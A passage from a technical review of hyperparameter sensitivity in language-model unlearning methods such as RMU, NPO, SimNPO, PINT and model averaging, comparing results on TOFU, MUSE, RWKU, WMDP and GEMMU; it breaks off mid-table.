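Choi and colleagues ran RMU with each of the five optimizers in their comparison. The table gives their combined score for memorization, privacy and utility on the one- and three-billion-parameter Llama models.

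| Optimizer | 1B, forget05 | 1B, forget10 | 3B, forget05 | 3B, forget10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Sophia | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Muon | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| KLShampoo | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| SOAP | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Retain model | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Most of these differences are small. SOAP beats AdamW by 0.01 to 0.04, about the size of the variation between seeds in the GradDiff runs. The exception is Sophia's 0.56 on forget10 with the smaller model, where unlearning went too far. Its memorization score was 0.84, well above the retain model's 0.65, and its utility was 0.36, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for the other optimizers.

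Equal scores can also reflect different outcomes. On forget05 with the larger model, AdamW and Muon both scored 0.72, but AdamW removed more of the memorized text (0.84 versus 0.75) and resembled the retain model less under privacy attacks (0.69 versus 0.77).

The optimizer made a larger difference on RWKU, where the targets are real people, than on WMDP. On RWKU, accuracy on the forget questions was about 10 percent with AdamW and 9 percent with SOAP, but accuracy on neighboring knowledge fell from 82 percent to 46 percent with AdamW and to 59 percent with SOAP. On WMDP, SOAP scored about one point higher on MMLU and forgot up to 1.4 points more.

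Choi and colleagues found that the forget and retain gradients disagreed most in the early and middle layers, where AdamW made relatively small updates. SOAP made larger updates there, especially in one of the first layers. It moved the forget activations further, while the retain activations drifted about as much as with AdamW. If those layers matter, the usual practice of training only three layers next to $\ell$ excludes some of the most useful weights. Dang and colleagues list this restriction as a limitation of their experiments.

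### Forget and retain texts that look alike

Some failures cannot be fixed by choosing another layer. Dang and colleagues repeated their Zephyr-7B sweep using biology papers and code repositories as retain text, the same kinds of sources as the forget text, instead of Wikipedia articles. At 26 of the 29 layers, biology accuracy stayed at 62 percent or higher. At layers 6 and 10 it fell below 30 percent, but MMLU accuracy also fell to about 30 percent. Layer 8 did badly on both, with 49.9 percent on biology and 38.3 percent on MMLU.

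The forget and retain texts share much of their vocabulary, so their activations are probably similar, and RMU then has to change the activations on one set while preserving nearly the same activations on the other. However, Dang and colleagues kept their other settings unchanged, including an α of 1,200 from the recipe that used Wikipedia. A lower α might have allowed more forgetting, though perhaps at the same cost to general knowledge.

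The same problem appeared in attempts to remove school and college subjects that MMLU tests. Unlearning at layer 7 cut accuracy on economics from 58 to 27 percent, but it also cut the average on the subjects the model should have kept from 59 to 39 percent. At every layer where those subjects lost less than 5 points, accuracy on economics stayed above 44 percent.

*Forget What Comes Next* includes a cleaner test. A one-billion-parameter Llama model learns the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, then has to forget 256 of the occupations and keep the majors. RMU brought accuracy on the occupations close to guessing, but accuracy on the majors fell from 99 to 19 percent, and tuning the layer and other settings did not close the gap. The forget loss explains why. For $m$ activations $z_j$ with average $\bar z$, it splits into two parts:

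$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_j\lVert z_j-cu\rVert^2=\lVert\bar z-cu\rVert^2+\frac{1}{m}\sum_j\lVert z_j-\bar z\rVert^2$$

The first term on the right-hand side moves the average activation to the target, and the second pulls all activations together into one point. If questions about a person's job and degree share most of their activation, collapsing the activations for one tends to collapse those for the other. Changing $c$ only moves that point.

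### Methods that choose where to edit

Tian and Zhou search for the attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that matter most for the forget set. They freeze the model, attach an adjustable multiplier to each component of each head's output, and train the multipliers on the forget text. They treat the heads whose multipliers change most as the most sensitive, and on Zephyr-7B these cluster in layers 5 to 9. The method then alternates between RMU updates and training small disturbances on the selected heads. These disturbances are meant to make the forgetting harder to undo.

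Before any attempt to undo the unlearning, this selection brought WMDP biology accuracy to 29.9 percent, compared with 30.8 for a random quarter of the heads, 36.1 for all heads, and 29.1 for plain RMU. Choosing heads therefore did not improve the initial forgetting over plain RMU. Tian and Zhou report no MMLU scores, so the effect on general ability is unknown. In their comparison of selection strategies, all heads came from the layer RMU uses, so the user still has to choose a layer, as well as the number of heads, the penalty on the multipliers, and the size of the disturbances.

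Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, tested whether methods that select their own targets find the right weights. They continued training OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters on invented people's personal details, and let each group of people change only its own random 5 percent of most of the weights. They therefore knew where each fact was stored. They compared three methods with an oracle that receives this information:

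- AlphaEdit rewrites the output matrices of chosen feedforward layers. It restricts the change to directions that activations for preserved facts do not use.
- MemFlex compares the forget and retain gradients and trains only the modules where they diverge.
- SimNPO trains all weights.
- OracleGrad runs GradDiff on exactly the weights that store the forget set.

Each method was tuned separately for each model with a grid search, using data about people outside the test set. The table lists the main values chosen.

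| Method | Same for both models | Changed from 1B to 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | layers 4 to 8; limit on edit size 0.5; threshold for unused directions 10⁻³; 50 gradient steps | KL penalty 1 to 0.0625; weight decay 1 to 0.5; batch size 5 to 1 |
| MemFlex | forget factor −0.6; retain factor 2; similarity threshold 0.92; 20 epochs | learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁴; gradient threshold 6 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ |
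| SimNPO | $\gamma$ 3; $\beta$ 10; $\delta$ 1.5; learning rate 10⁻⁴; 200 epochs | $\alpha$ 0.01 to 0.5 |
| OracleGrad | 200 epochs | $\gamma$ 5 to 1; $\alpha$ 1 to 0.5; learning rate 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

AlphaEdit improved the least despite needing the most tuning. Stronger settings lowered forget and retain scores almost equally, because questions in the same format produce overlapping activations. For example, if preserved facts use only the horizontal direction in a two-dimensional space, AlphaEdit can act only through the vertical one. A forget activation of (1, 0.1) then needs an edit ten times as strong as one of (0.1, 1). On email addresses with the smaller model, AlphaEdit still predicted 63 percent of the forget tokens correctly and only 59 percent of the retain tokens. The corresponding figures were 37 and 98 percent for MemFlex, and 18 and 100 percent for SimNPO.

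Boglioni and colleagues describe SimNPO's tuning as relatively straightforward. But on the seven-billion-parameter model, the chosen settings lowered MMLU scores by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of personal detail, while no other method lowered them by more than 1.5. The search evidently gave too little weight to general ability, which can make settings easier to find.

One test of each method's precision measured how well the size or direction of a weight's change predicted whether that weight stored the forget set. AlphaEdit and MemFlex scored 0.50, which is chance level, SimNPO scored 0.51 to 0.52, and OracleGrad scored 0.91. The test disadvantages methods that select whole modules, because the storing weights are scattered randomly across the modules, and knowledge in ordinary models may be arranged differently. However, AlphaEdit and MemFlex were no more precise when scored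 only within the modules they edited.

OracleGrad shows how much good targeting could help. On email addresses it left 1.6 percent of forget tokens correct, kept every retain token and lost at most about 1.5 points on MMLU. It did this with GradDiff, which had a narrow range of workable settings in the earlier sweeps. Even with the exact edit location known, the strength of the edit still needed tuning. From one model to the other, the ratio of forget to retain weight fell from 5 to 2 and the learning rate halved.

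### PINT and the final layer

PINT, the method in *Forget What Comes Next*, avoids the choice of a reading layer by always using the last one, from which the model predicts the next token. It does not push activations toward a target. Instead, it tries to make them uninformative about the token that follows, using a measure of statistical dependence called HSIC (the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion):

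$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\frac{1}{m^2}\,\text{tr}(KHLH)+\mathcal{L}_r$$

Here $m$ is the number of forget tokens in the batch. $K_{ij}$ is the similarity between the activations at positions $i$ and $j$, and $L_{ij}$ is 1 if the same token follows both positions and 0 otherwise. $H$ subtracts averages, and $\mathcal{L}_r$ is RMU's retain loss moved to the last layer. The forgetting strength λ weights the forget term.

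An example with four positions shows what makes HSIC high. Suppose "florist" follows two of the positions and "doctor" follows the other two, and that similarity is 1 for identical activations and 0 for distant ones.

| Activations at the four positions | HSIC |
|---|---|
| identical when the same word follows, distant otherwise | 0.25 |
| each "florist" position identical to one "doctor" position | 0 |
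| all four identical | 0 |
| all four distant from each other | 0.125 |

All four activations are identical in the third row, which is the outcome RMU is meant to produce. PINT also allows the arrangement in the second row, where the activations still differ but no longer carry information about the next word. This looser requirement probably explains why PINT kept 97 percent accuracy on the invented people's majors.

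The last row shows how a bad bandwidth can stop PINT from working. Similarity between two activations is $\exp(-\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, so the bandwidth σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. PINT sets σ from the median distance in the first batch, which gives about 100 on TOFU. The typical distance is then about 141, and the typical similarity 0.37. With σ at 10, the typical similarity would be about 10⁻⁴³, effectively zero, and small movements in the activations would not change the loss. In the experiments, fixed values of 1, 5 and 10 prevented nearly all forgetting. Like RMU's $c$, σ must be set relative to the scale of the activations, but PINT measures that scale automatically.

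The related choices matter little under the median rule. At the retain model's level of forgetting, recomputing the bandwidth for every batch changed utility by at most 0.002, and four similarity functions gave utilities within 0.005 of each other. Computing HSIC over more or fewer than 32 answers at a time lowered utility by 0.005 to 0.031 on the two larger TOFU splits.

The forgetting strength matters much more. *Forget What Comes Next* proves an upper limit on how far the share of forget tokens the model predicts correctly can exceed guessing:

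$$\text{excess over guessing}\le C_\theta\sqrt{\text{HSIC}}$$

The factor $C_\theta$ depends on the model and could grow as HSIC shrinks, so the proof alone does not guarantee forgetting. In the sweeps of λ, on models with up to seven billion parameters, $C_\theta$ never grew enough to cancel the decline in HSIC, and both the limit and the actual memorization fell as λ rose.

The answers changed along with the scores. On forget10, with the learning rate fixed, a weak λ left fluent answers that often still contained the facts. A moderate λ, which gave the closest behavior of the three to the retain model, replaced many facts with plausible inventions but turned some answers into gibberish. A strong λ mostly produced empty answers. The model as a whole did not collapse abruptly, and its answers on retained data stayed fluent. But users who want the model to behave as if it had never seen the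 data must find the moderate range themselves.

PINT also needs a learning rate and, in some settings, a choice of layers. It trains all layers on TOFU and MUSE. On WMDP with Zephyr-7B, it uses activations from the last layer but updates only the feedforward output matrices of layers 5 to 7, the same weights that RMU's 2024 recipe updates.

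## Carrying settings to other models and data, and the cost of searching

Hyperparameter sensitivity would be a smaller problem if users could tune a method once, on a small model and a public benchmark, and reuse the settings for every later removal request. The evidence that settings carry over is fairly good when only the size of the model changes, but much weaker when the data change.

### The same methods on different data

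Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, tuned five existing methods on TOFU and both parts of MUSE. These were baselines for their own method, an extra loss term that pushes the activations of forget examples away from those of retain examples. All runs lasted ten epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

| Method | Setting | MUSE books | MUSE news | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
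| GradDiff | forget weight γ | 0.01 | 1 | 0.4 |
| NPO | β | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| SimNPO | β | 1 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| UNDIAL | strength $s$ | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| PDU | warm-up epochs | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 |

GradDiff's forget weight varies by a factor of 100 and SimNPO's β by a factor of 30. The range for β is wide enough to effectively change the method, and with the value for news, SimNPO is close to gradient ascent. When an answer's average surprise per token has risen to 3, which means the model has largely forgotten it, the answer keeps 93 percent of its maximum weight under SimNPO's weight formula with the β for news, 10 percent with the β for books and 2 percent with the β for TOFU.

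Text length may explain the change in NPO's β, because NPO sums the drop in log-probability over all tokens. If each token's log-probability drops by 0.25, the total drop is 10 for a 40-token answer and 100 for a 400-token passage. Multiplying by a β of 0.4 for the answer and 0.05 for the passage gives similar values, 4 and 5. But SimNPO divides by length, so length cannot explain why its β differs twentyfold between books and news.

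Part of the spread may come from the fixed learning rate, since the other settings have to make up for steps that are too large or too small. For example, UNDIAL's strength hardly changed, but its results did. After unlearning with UNDIAL, the model still predicted 95 percent of the forget tokens from the books correctly. A higher learning rate might have helped more than any change in strength.

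GradDiff had a similar problem on the books dataset. With a forget weight of 0.01, the model still predicted 94 percent of the forget tokens. In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang and colleagues tried only weights from 0.2 to 1 on this dataset, with a different seven-billion-parameter model. The run they selected erased all measured memorization but reduced utility from 67 to 29. A good weight may lie between 0.01 and 0.2, or there may be none at these learning rates.

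Tang and Khanna's table is evidence that the best setting differs between datasets. But they report only the values they chose, not the scores of the values they rejected, so we don't know how much a user would lose by keeping the old setting.

### Tuning on a small model first

Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, tuned each method in two stages to avoid a full search on a large model. On TOFU, they first ran 50 trials per method on forget10 with the one-billion-parameter Llama model, varying all the method's main settings. The search started from the values recommended in the method's original paper and used Bayesian optimization, which chooses each new trial based on the results of earlier ones. They then moved the best settings to the eight-billion-parameter model and ran five trials that changed only the learning rate, by at most a factor of five in either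 direction.

The search on RWKU started from the TOFU settings and used Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. It first ran 20 one-epoch trials at a fixed learning rate, then five full-length trials to tune the learning rate. The table gives the chosen learning rates in units of 10⁻⁶. ATWU, the paper's own method, learns how much each token should count during unlearning.

| Method | Rate, TOFU 1B | Rate, TOFU 8B | Rate, RWKU | γ/α, TOFU | γ/α, RWKU |
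|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 19 | 19 | 1.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| JensUn | 40 | 27 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| WGA | 16 | 16 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 13 |
| SatImp | 20 | 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 11 |
| ATWU | 20 | 15 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| DPO | 23 | 31 | 12 | 25 | 0.04 |
| NPO | 26 | 26 | 26 | 0.03 | 7.6 |
| SimNPO | 21 | 29 | 21 | 1.2 | 5.3 |

Except for RMU's, no learning rate in the table changed by more than a factor of 1.5 between the two Llama models, and four did not change at all. Five trials over a 25-fold range are a coarse search, but they suggest that a rate found on the small model is a good starting point for the large one. RMU's rate rose from 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, close to the highest value allowed. Its layer and steering coefficient came from the smaller model. Layer 4 is a quarter of the way through that model but only an eighth of the way through the larger one, so the higher rate may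 partly compensate for a less suitable layer.

On RWKU, the first five methods in the table needed learning rates 4 to 17 times lower than on the larger TOFU model. Yüce and colleagues expected this because Singh and colleagues had already reported that GradDiff and JensUn need much smaller rates on RWKU. Yüce and colleagues therefore divided the starting rates of GradDiff, JensUn, WGA and SatImp by ten. In the second stage, they searched all five methods only between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, so no trial in that stage tested the TOFU rates. Within that range, the results favor low values. When GradDiff's rate rose from 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, word overlap with the true answers fell only from 0.05 to 0.03 on the forget questions, but from 0.45 to 0.35 on neighboring knowledge.

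From TOFU to RWKU, NPO's learning rate stayed the same, but its ratio of forget to retain weight rose about 260-fold, while DPO's fell almost 600-fold. The change of data may not be the main reason for these shifts. Yüce and colleagues chose the weights in one-epoch trials and then trained for five epochs, and a forget weight that suits one epoch may be too strong for five. NPO's final run lowered the score on retain questions by 39 percent on RWKU, compared with 5 percent on TOFU. The two benchmarks also differed in the model, the learning-rate schedule and the form of the forget text, which was paragraphs in RWKU and questions in TOFU.

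### Smaller forget sets

Yüce and colleagues also reused the settings they had found on forget10 for the two smaller TOFU splits, forget01 and forget05. A language model judged the answers to several paraphrases of each question. For each forget question, only the most revealing answer counted. The net score in the next table is the percentage drop in the judge's score on forget questions minus the percentage drop in its average score on retain questions, with negative results set to zero. Each cell lists the net scores for forget01, forget05 and forget10, in that order.

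| Method | 1B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0 / 8 / 25 | 2 / 0 / 22 |
| JensUn | 4 / 3 / 83 | 0 / 88 / 88 |
| WGA | 0 / 35 / 42 | 50 / 68 / 62 |
| SatImp | 31 / 36 / 61 | 40 / 73 / 76 |
| ATWU | 30 / 45 / 78 | 50 / 78 / 92 |
| DPO | 72 / 34 / 32 | 71 / 43 / 45 |
| NPO | 41 / 37 / 55 | 46 / 38 / 43 |
| SimNPO | 34 / 30 / 34 | 48 / 38 / 63 |

WGA, SatImp and ATWU did worst on forget01 with both models. All runs lasted ten epochs, so runs on forget01 had a tenth as many weight updates as runs on forget10. With settings that suit the larger split, training probably stops too early on the smaller one. ATWU also has fewer examples to learn its token weights from.

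JensUn's results varied most, although it worked across a fourfold range of retain weights in its developers' sweep. With the larger model, it lowered the judge's score on forget questions by 5 percent on forget01 and by 99 percent on forget05. With the smaller model, it lowered the retain score by 97 percent on forget05 but by only 15 percent on forget10, where it trained for twice as long. The amount of training cannot explain why the drop was larger on forget05, so that result may be due to chance.

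DPO showed the opposite trend and did best on the smallest split. NPO's scores changed comparatively little but were never very high. Each result comes from a single run, and one question on forget01 is worth 2.5 percent of the test, so small differences in that column mean little.

### Other models

Tang and Khanna used the same forget weights and values of β for Llama models with three and eight billion parameters, but the models behaved differently. With GradDiff, PrivLeak was −2 on the smaller model, close to the ideal of zero, and 51 on the larger one, a sign of over-unlearning. They tuned the temperature of their own loss term separately, and the chosen value differed between the two models for all five methods. They tried 20 combinations of temperature and loss variant for each method, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

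The same settings can also affect model families differently. When Yang and colleagues used the same settings on Llama and Qwen models, the Qwen models over-unlearned more.

The learning rates from GEMMU seem to give mixed evidence on whether a setting carries over between models. Chew and colleagues chose the same rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B for four of eight methods, but three of those rates were the highest in both grids, so the true optimum could still differ between the models. For GradDiff and KL minimization, they did not try LLaVA's chosen rate on Qwen3-VL. Gradient ascent and LLMU were the only methods for which they tested LLaVA's rate on Qwen3-VL and found a better one, and the two rates differed by factors of 2 and 2.5.

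### Knowledge from fine-tuning and from pretraining

Models learn about TOFU's invented authors in a short fine-tuning run, but they usually learn the target of a real unlearning request in pretraining. In the GEMMU runs described earlier, models forgot invented people and landmarks learned in fine-tuning much faster than real ones learned in pretraining. This held for both LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, even though Chew and colleagues had selected the settings using only real concepts and reused them for the invented ones.

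Under the distance model from the section on learning rates, this difference could narrow the working range. The weights must move at least $r/K$ to lower the target score by $r$, and at most $\sqrt{2C/\mu}$ to lose no more than $C$ of other knowledge. Pretrained knowledge could have a smaller $K$, because the language model learned it from many texts and each step removes less of it. It could also have a larger $\mu$, because it overlaps more with other knowledge. Suppose $K$ is half as large and $\mu$ four times as large. The lower limit then doubles and the upper limit halves. If distance is proportional to the learning rate, a working range from 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁵ shrinks to the single value 2 × 10⁻⁵. The smallest possible loss of other knowledge, $\mu r^2/(2K^2)$, becomes 16 times as large.

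This may also resolve an apparent conflict with the RWKU results. Slower forgetting calls for longer or stronger training, yet several methods needed lower learning rates on RWKU, which also targets pretrained knowledge. GEMMU's curves measure only forgetting, not damage to other knowledge. On RWKU, GradDiff removed nearly all the targeted answers even at the lowest rates, so damage to neighboring knowledge determined the best rate. Forgetting pretrained knowledge could require larger weight changes, while a change of a given size does more damage. Neither experiment isolates the effect of where the knowledge came from, because GEMMU's real and invented concepts also differ in their images and facts, and RWKU differs from TOFU in many other ways.

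### What a search costs

Yang and colleagues say that setting up a method takes up to seven tuning rounds, with six more after a change of model or dataset. These are also the numbers of runs they allowed each method in their experiments, so the figures are budgets and don't show when further tuning stops helping.

Training takes up most of the time. On the three-billion-parameter Llama model and forget10, a GradDiff run took 18 minutes and an NPO run 31. A full evaluation took under 4 minutes, and a test of extraction strength alone took about 7 seconds. A search therefore costs

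$$\text{total time}=n_{\text{runs}}\,T_{\text{run}}+n_{\text{tests}}\,T_{\text{test}}+T_{\text{full}}$$

where $T_{\text{full}}$ is the full evaluation of the selected model. For NPO on the one-billion-parameter model, seven runs of 20.5 minutes, seven quick tests and one full evaluation add up to 2.4 GPU-hours. With the eight-billion-parameter model, the same search takes 8.4.

Seven runs is a small search. Yang and colleagues list three values each for SatImp's learning rate, forget weight and two exponents, which makes 81 combinations per seed. Yüce and colleagues' 50 trials would take about 17 hours for NPO on the one-billion-parameter model at the speed above.

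Quick tests make such searches affordable, but they can rank the wrong run first. Yüce and colleagues tuned on extraction strength because one pass of their judge-based evaluation cost about $180. Extraction strength requires an exact match, so a model that repeats all of an answer but the last word scores zero, as if it had forgotten everything. In their tests on forget10, a version of UNDIAL that targets only nouns had almost the same gap between retain and forget extraction strength as ATWU (0.712 and 0.717), but its net score from the judge was 35, compared with 78 for ATWU.

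### Averaging models instead of tuning

Yang and colleagues' remedy, EfficientSoup, replaces most of the training runs with weighted averages of models that already exist. (A "soup" is a model whose weights are an average of several models' weights.) It works as follows:

1. Train two unlearned models. In the main experiments, they use the method's recommended settings and differ only in their random seed.
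2. Test extraction strength on the forget and retain sets for both. Call the better model $\theta_1$ and the other $\theta_2$.
3. Average the original model $\theta_o$ with $\theta_1$ to get $(1-t)\theta_o+t\theta_1$. Search for the best $t$ between 0 and 1 by repeatedly narrowing the interval, and keep the best model found.
4. Repeat the search between that model and $\theta_2$, with a share $s$ for the model from step 3.

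The final model is

$$\theta=(1-t)s\,\theta_o+ts\,\theta_1+(1-s)\,\theta_2$$

If both searches settle on 0.75, for example, the result is 19 percent original model, 56 percent $\theta_1$ and 25 percent $\theta_2$.

Step 3 helps when unlearning has gone too far. It moves the model part of the way back, as a lower learning rate or fewer epochs would, but without another training run. Training loss predicts test scores poorly, so every candidate needs to be tested. Step 4 helps when the two unlearned models have different flaws. If they are equally good and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the best average multiplies the excess in the squared deviation score by $(1+\rho)/2$, so averaging gives no improvement when the errors are identical.

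On TOFU, the procedure needs two training runs, eight quick tests and one full evaluation. The next table compares this procedure with the best of seven tuned runs on forget10, using the one-billion-parameter Llama model. LUNAR moves the model's activations on forget questions toward its activations on questions it cannot answer.

| Method | Statistical score | Text quality | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
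| GradDiff | 6.118 → 7.355 | 0.230 → 1.021 | 1.27 → 0.40 |
| NPO | 5.722 → 7.083 | 4.452 → 5.272 | 2.44 → 0.73 |
| SimNPO | 6.892 → 7.095 | 4.983 → 6.127 | 1.77 → 0.54 |
| WGA | 6.751 → 7.490 | 0.672 → 2.581 | 1.29 → 0.41 |
| LUNAR | 7.292 → 7.618 | 7.476 → 7.696 | 1.27 → 0.40 |
| BS-T | 7.811 → 8.146 | 7.687 → 7.856 | 1.28 → 0.40 |

Every score in the table improved, in less than a third of the time. However, the search has to be fine enough. With GradDiff on the three-billion-parameter model, narrowing each interval twice gave a statistical score of 7.14, three times 7.65 and four times 7.78. The choice of the two models mattered less. Pairs that differed in seed, learning rate or loss weight all scored between 7.69 and 7.78.

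Averaging moved GradDiff ahead of SimNPO on the statistical score, but GradDiff's text quality was far lower, at 1.021 against 6.127. Text quality is a separate measure in which GPT-4o rates the answers to forget questions for fluency, relevance, freedom from invented facts and distance from the true answer. Under its instructions, refusals get the highest relevance ratings, which puts a model that answers with plausible inventions at a disadvantage.

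The statistical score is the root mean square of an erasing score and a retention score, both out of 10, so a high score on one can offset a failure on the other. In one Qwen run, GradDiff had an erasing score of 8.4 because the forget answers had almost zero probability. A model with that erasing score and a retention score of zero would get 5.9 overall, more than the tuned NPO model in the table. On forget05 with the eight-billion-parameter model, averaging raised GradDiff's statistical score from 6.79 to 7.32 while its text quality fell from 0.14 to 0.09. A user who selects models by the statistical score alone could therefore choose one that writes nonsense.

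For users who have already tuned a method, PerformanceSoup averages the runs they have. It starts with the best run, adds the others in order of quality with more weight for better runs, and keeps each addition only if the score does not drop. With seven runs this takes six extra quick tests, and it raised GradDiff on the one-billion-parameter model to 7.485. (The published weights subtract the deviation score from 1, which works only if that score is first rescaled from 0–100 to 0–1. Otherwise the worse models would get more weight.)

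The gains were smaller on other benchmarks. On MUSE's books, averaging raised GradDiff's utility from 28.6 to 34.5, compared with 67 for the original model. On WMDP, it raised GradDiff's MMLU accuracy from 44 to 49 percent, compared with 58.5 before unlearning, and slightly lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions. The time saved was only about 60 percent, because these tests had no quick substitute for a full evaluation.

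Averaging does not remove the need for good starting settings. The averaged model lies between its source models, so if both unlearned models have forgotten too little, no average of them can forget enough. If one has collapsed, moving it back toward the original model undoes the forgetting along with the damage. Default settings should therefore be as strong as possible without ruining the model, and users still need test runs to check this for a new model or dataset. The automatic balancing methods described earlier also require users to choose a bound or a step size.

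The search also optimizes only extraction strength, and it aims for zero extraction rather than resemblance to a retain model. Yang and colleagues found that averaged models resisted jailbreak prompts and questions in French about as well as tuned ones. When they retrained the models on the forget set for one epoch, some averaged models resisted relearning better than their tuned counterparts and others worse.

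## Whether reported wins survive when every method is tuned

Most papers that introduce an unlearning method include a table in which it outscores older ones. A reader who goes from "A scored higher than B" to "A is the better method" relies on four assumptions:

1. Both methods ran at settings inside their working range.
2. Each method's search included its best settings, or came close to them.
3. The selection rule favored the same qualities as the score in the table.
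4. The gap is larger than the variation between seeds.

Here "better" means only that A can reach a higher score than B. Let $S_A^*$ be the highest average score A can reach at any setting, $m_A$ the amount by which its settings in the paper fall short of that, and $\varepsilon_A$ the luck of the seed. The same symbols with B describe the other method. Then

$$\text{reported gap}=(S_A^*-S_B^*)+(m_B-m_A)+(\varepsilon_A-\varepsilon_B)$$

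Only the first bracket compares the methods themselves. Suppose A can reach 60 points and B can reach 63, but A's run falls 1 point short of its best and B's falls 10 points short. Ignoring seed luck, A scores 59 and B scores 53, so the paper reports that A wins by 6 points.

### One configuration for every method

Running all methods at the same settings is the easiest way to leave one outside its working range. Chew and colleagues checked eight earlier unlearning benchmarks for image-and-text models, using the released code where a paper gave no details. Five use one shared configuration, two tune each method separately, and one does not list its settings. One of the five, OFFSIDE, dates from 2026, so the practice is current. Chew and colleagues add that shared settings are also common in text-only unlearning.

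Comparing methods at a shared hyperparameter value is fair only if that value falls within every method's working range. Chew and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B with RMU and KL minimization. They scored each method by its average result on retain questions minus its average result on forget questions, using new images and rephrased questions. RMU won clearly at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, where KL minimization seemed to have no effect, but KL minimization won by a wide margin at 5 × 10⁻⁵.

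The result at 5 × 10⁻⁵ is more trustworthy because separate searches chose that rate for both methods. In the final results, KL minimization scores 34.0, RMU scores 17.9, and the untouched model scores −3.8. If KL minimization still scored close to the untouched model at 10⁻⁵, that run was about 38 points below its score in the final results, a gap more than twice its 16-point lead over RMU there.

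Verdicts on whole methods can have the same weakness. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) rate eleven methods on TOFU against four criteria and find that NPO fails to preserve retained knowledge on forget10. But on the same split, the NPO run that Choi and colleagues selected for the one-billion-parameter Llama model kept 97 percent of the original utility. The two groups measured retention differently, so their results do not strictly contradict each other, but a verdict on NPO needs evidence from more than one setting.

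Tiwary and colleagues also propose an add-on for existing methods. The original model drafts each answer, and the add-on rejects drafts to which the unlearned model assigns a much lower probability than the original does. On forget01, it raises the retention score of a method called CEU from 0.254 to 0.972. Milder CEU settings might have recovered some of the lost retention without the add-on.

### GEMMU's rankings after separate searches

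Chew and colleagues searched settings for nine methods on each of two models. The table gives the score described above, averaged over the published results for six kinds of question, with the rank in parentheses. MANU removes neurons that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 60.9 (1) | 53.6 (2) |
| "I don't know" training | 34.4 (2) | 31.4 (3) |
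| KL minimization | 34.0 (3) | 0.6 (7) |
| SCRUB | 31.1 (4) | 59.0 (1) |
| RMU | 17.9 (5) | 31.3 (4) |
| MANU | 4.2 (6) | 21.6 (5) |
| LLMU | 1.6 (7) | 1.2 (6) |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 (8) | −0.6 (8) |
| NPO | −0.1 (9) | −1.2 (9) |

GradDiff, one of the oldest methods, does well on both models. Chew and colleagues name GradDiff and SCRUB as the strongest overall, although SCRUB ranks fourth on LLaVA. The methods ranked second to fourth there are within 3.3 points of each other, and all runs used one seed, so their order is uncertain. On Qwen3-VL, "I don't know" training and RMU differ by less than 0.1 points.

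KL minimization drops from third place on LLaVA to seventh on Qwen3-VL. Its learning-rate search on Qwen3-VL stopped at 2 × 10⁻⁵, below the best rate on LLaVA. The chosen run scores 0.6, close to the untouched model's −1.5, so it barely changed the model. RMU's 31-point lead on Qwen3-VL may therefore be misleading in the same way as the result at 10⁻⁵ on LLaVA.

Another likely reason NPO came last is that it had no retain loss. Chew and colleagues describe its loss without a retain term, and they tuned only its learning rate and β. On Qwen3-VL, NPO reduced the average forget score from 73 to 36 and the average retain score from 71 to 35, as one would expect without a retain loss. GradDiff has a retain loss, so if NPO had none, the gap between them reflects the retain loss as much as the forget loss, and tuning β would not have closed it.

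The score also rises when a method teaches the model new things. "I don't know" training raised LLaVA's average retain score from 57 to 71, evidently because it also trains on the retain answers. KL minimization only preserves the model's existing predictions, so it is unlikely to produce such a gain. If retain scores above the original level earned no credit, KL minimization would score 33 on LLaVA, well ahead of "I don't know" training and SCRUB at 20 each, though GradDiff would still be first at 55. On Qwen3-VL, SCRUB's lead over GradDiff would shrink from about 5 points to 1.4.

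In published results, MANU beat GradDiff on MLLMU-Bench, one of the five benchmarks with shared settings, but on GEMMU it trails GradDiff by 57 points on LLaVA and 32 on Qwen3-VL. GEMMU tunes each method separately, but it also targets knowledge from pretraining and tests it on new images, so tuning may not explain the whole reversal. GradDiff's high rank does not make it safe to use, because on LLaVA it lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about retain images from 72 to 48 percent.

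### Choosing runs by one score and reporting another

A thorough search can still pick the wrong run if it ranks runs differently from the final score. In OpenUnlearning, Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU with the one-billion-parameter Llama model. They state a budget of 27 trials per method, but the grids they list contain 20 combinations for GradDiff and IdkNLL, 24 for SimNPO and 27 for the rest.

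Each method's run was chosen by the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and a utility score. The main ranking added privacy as a third component. An appendix ranks the same checkpoints without privacy.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined, with privacy | Combined, without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
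| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
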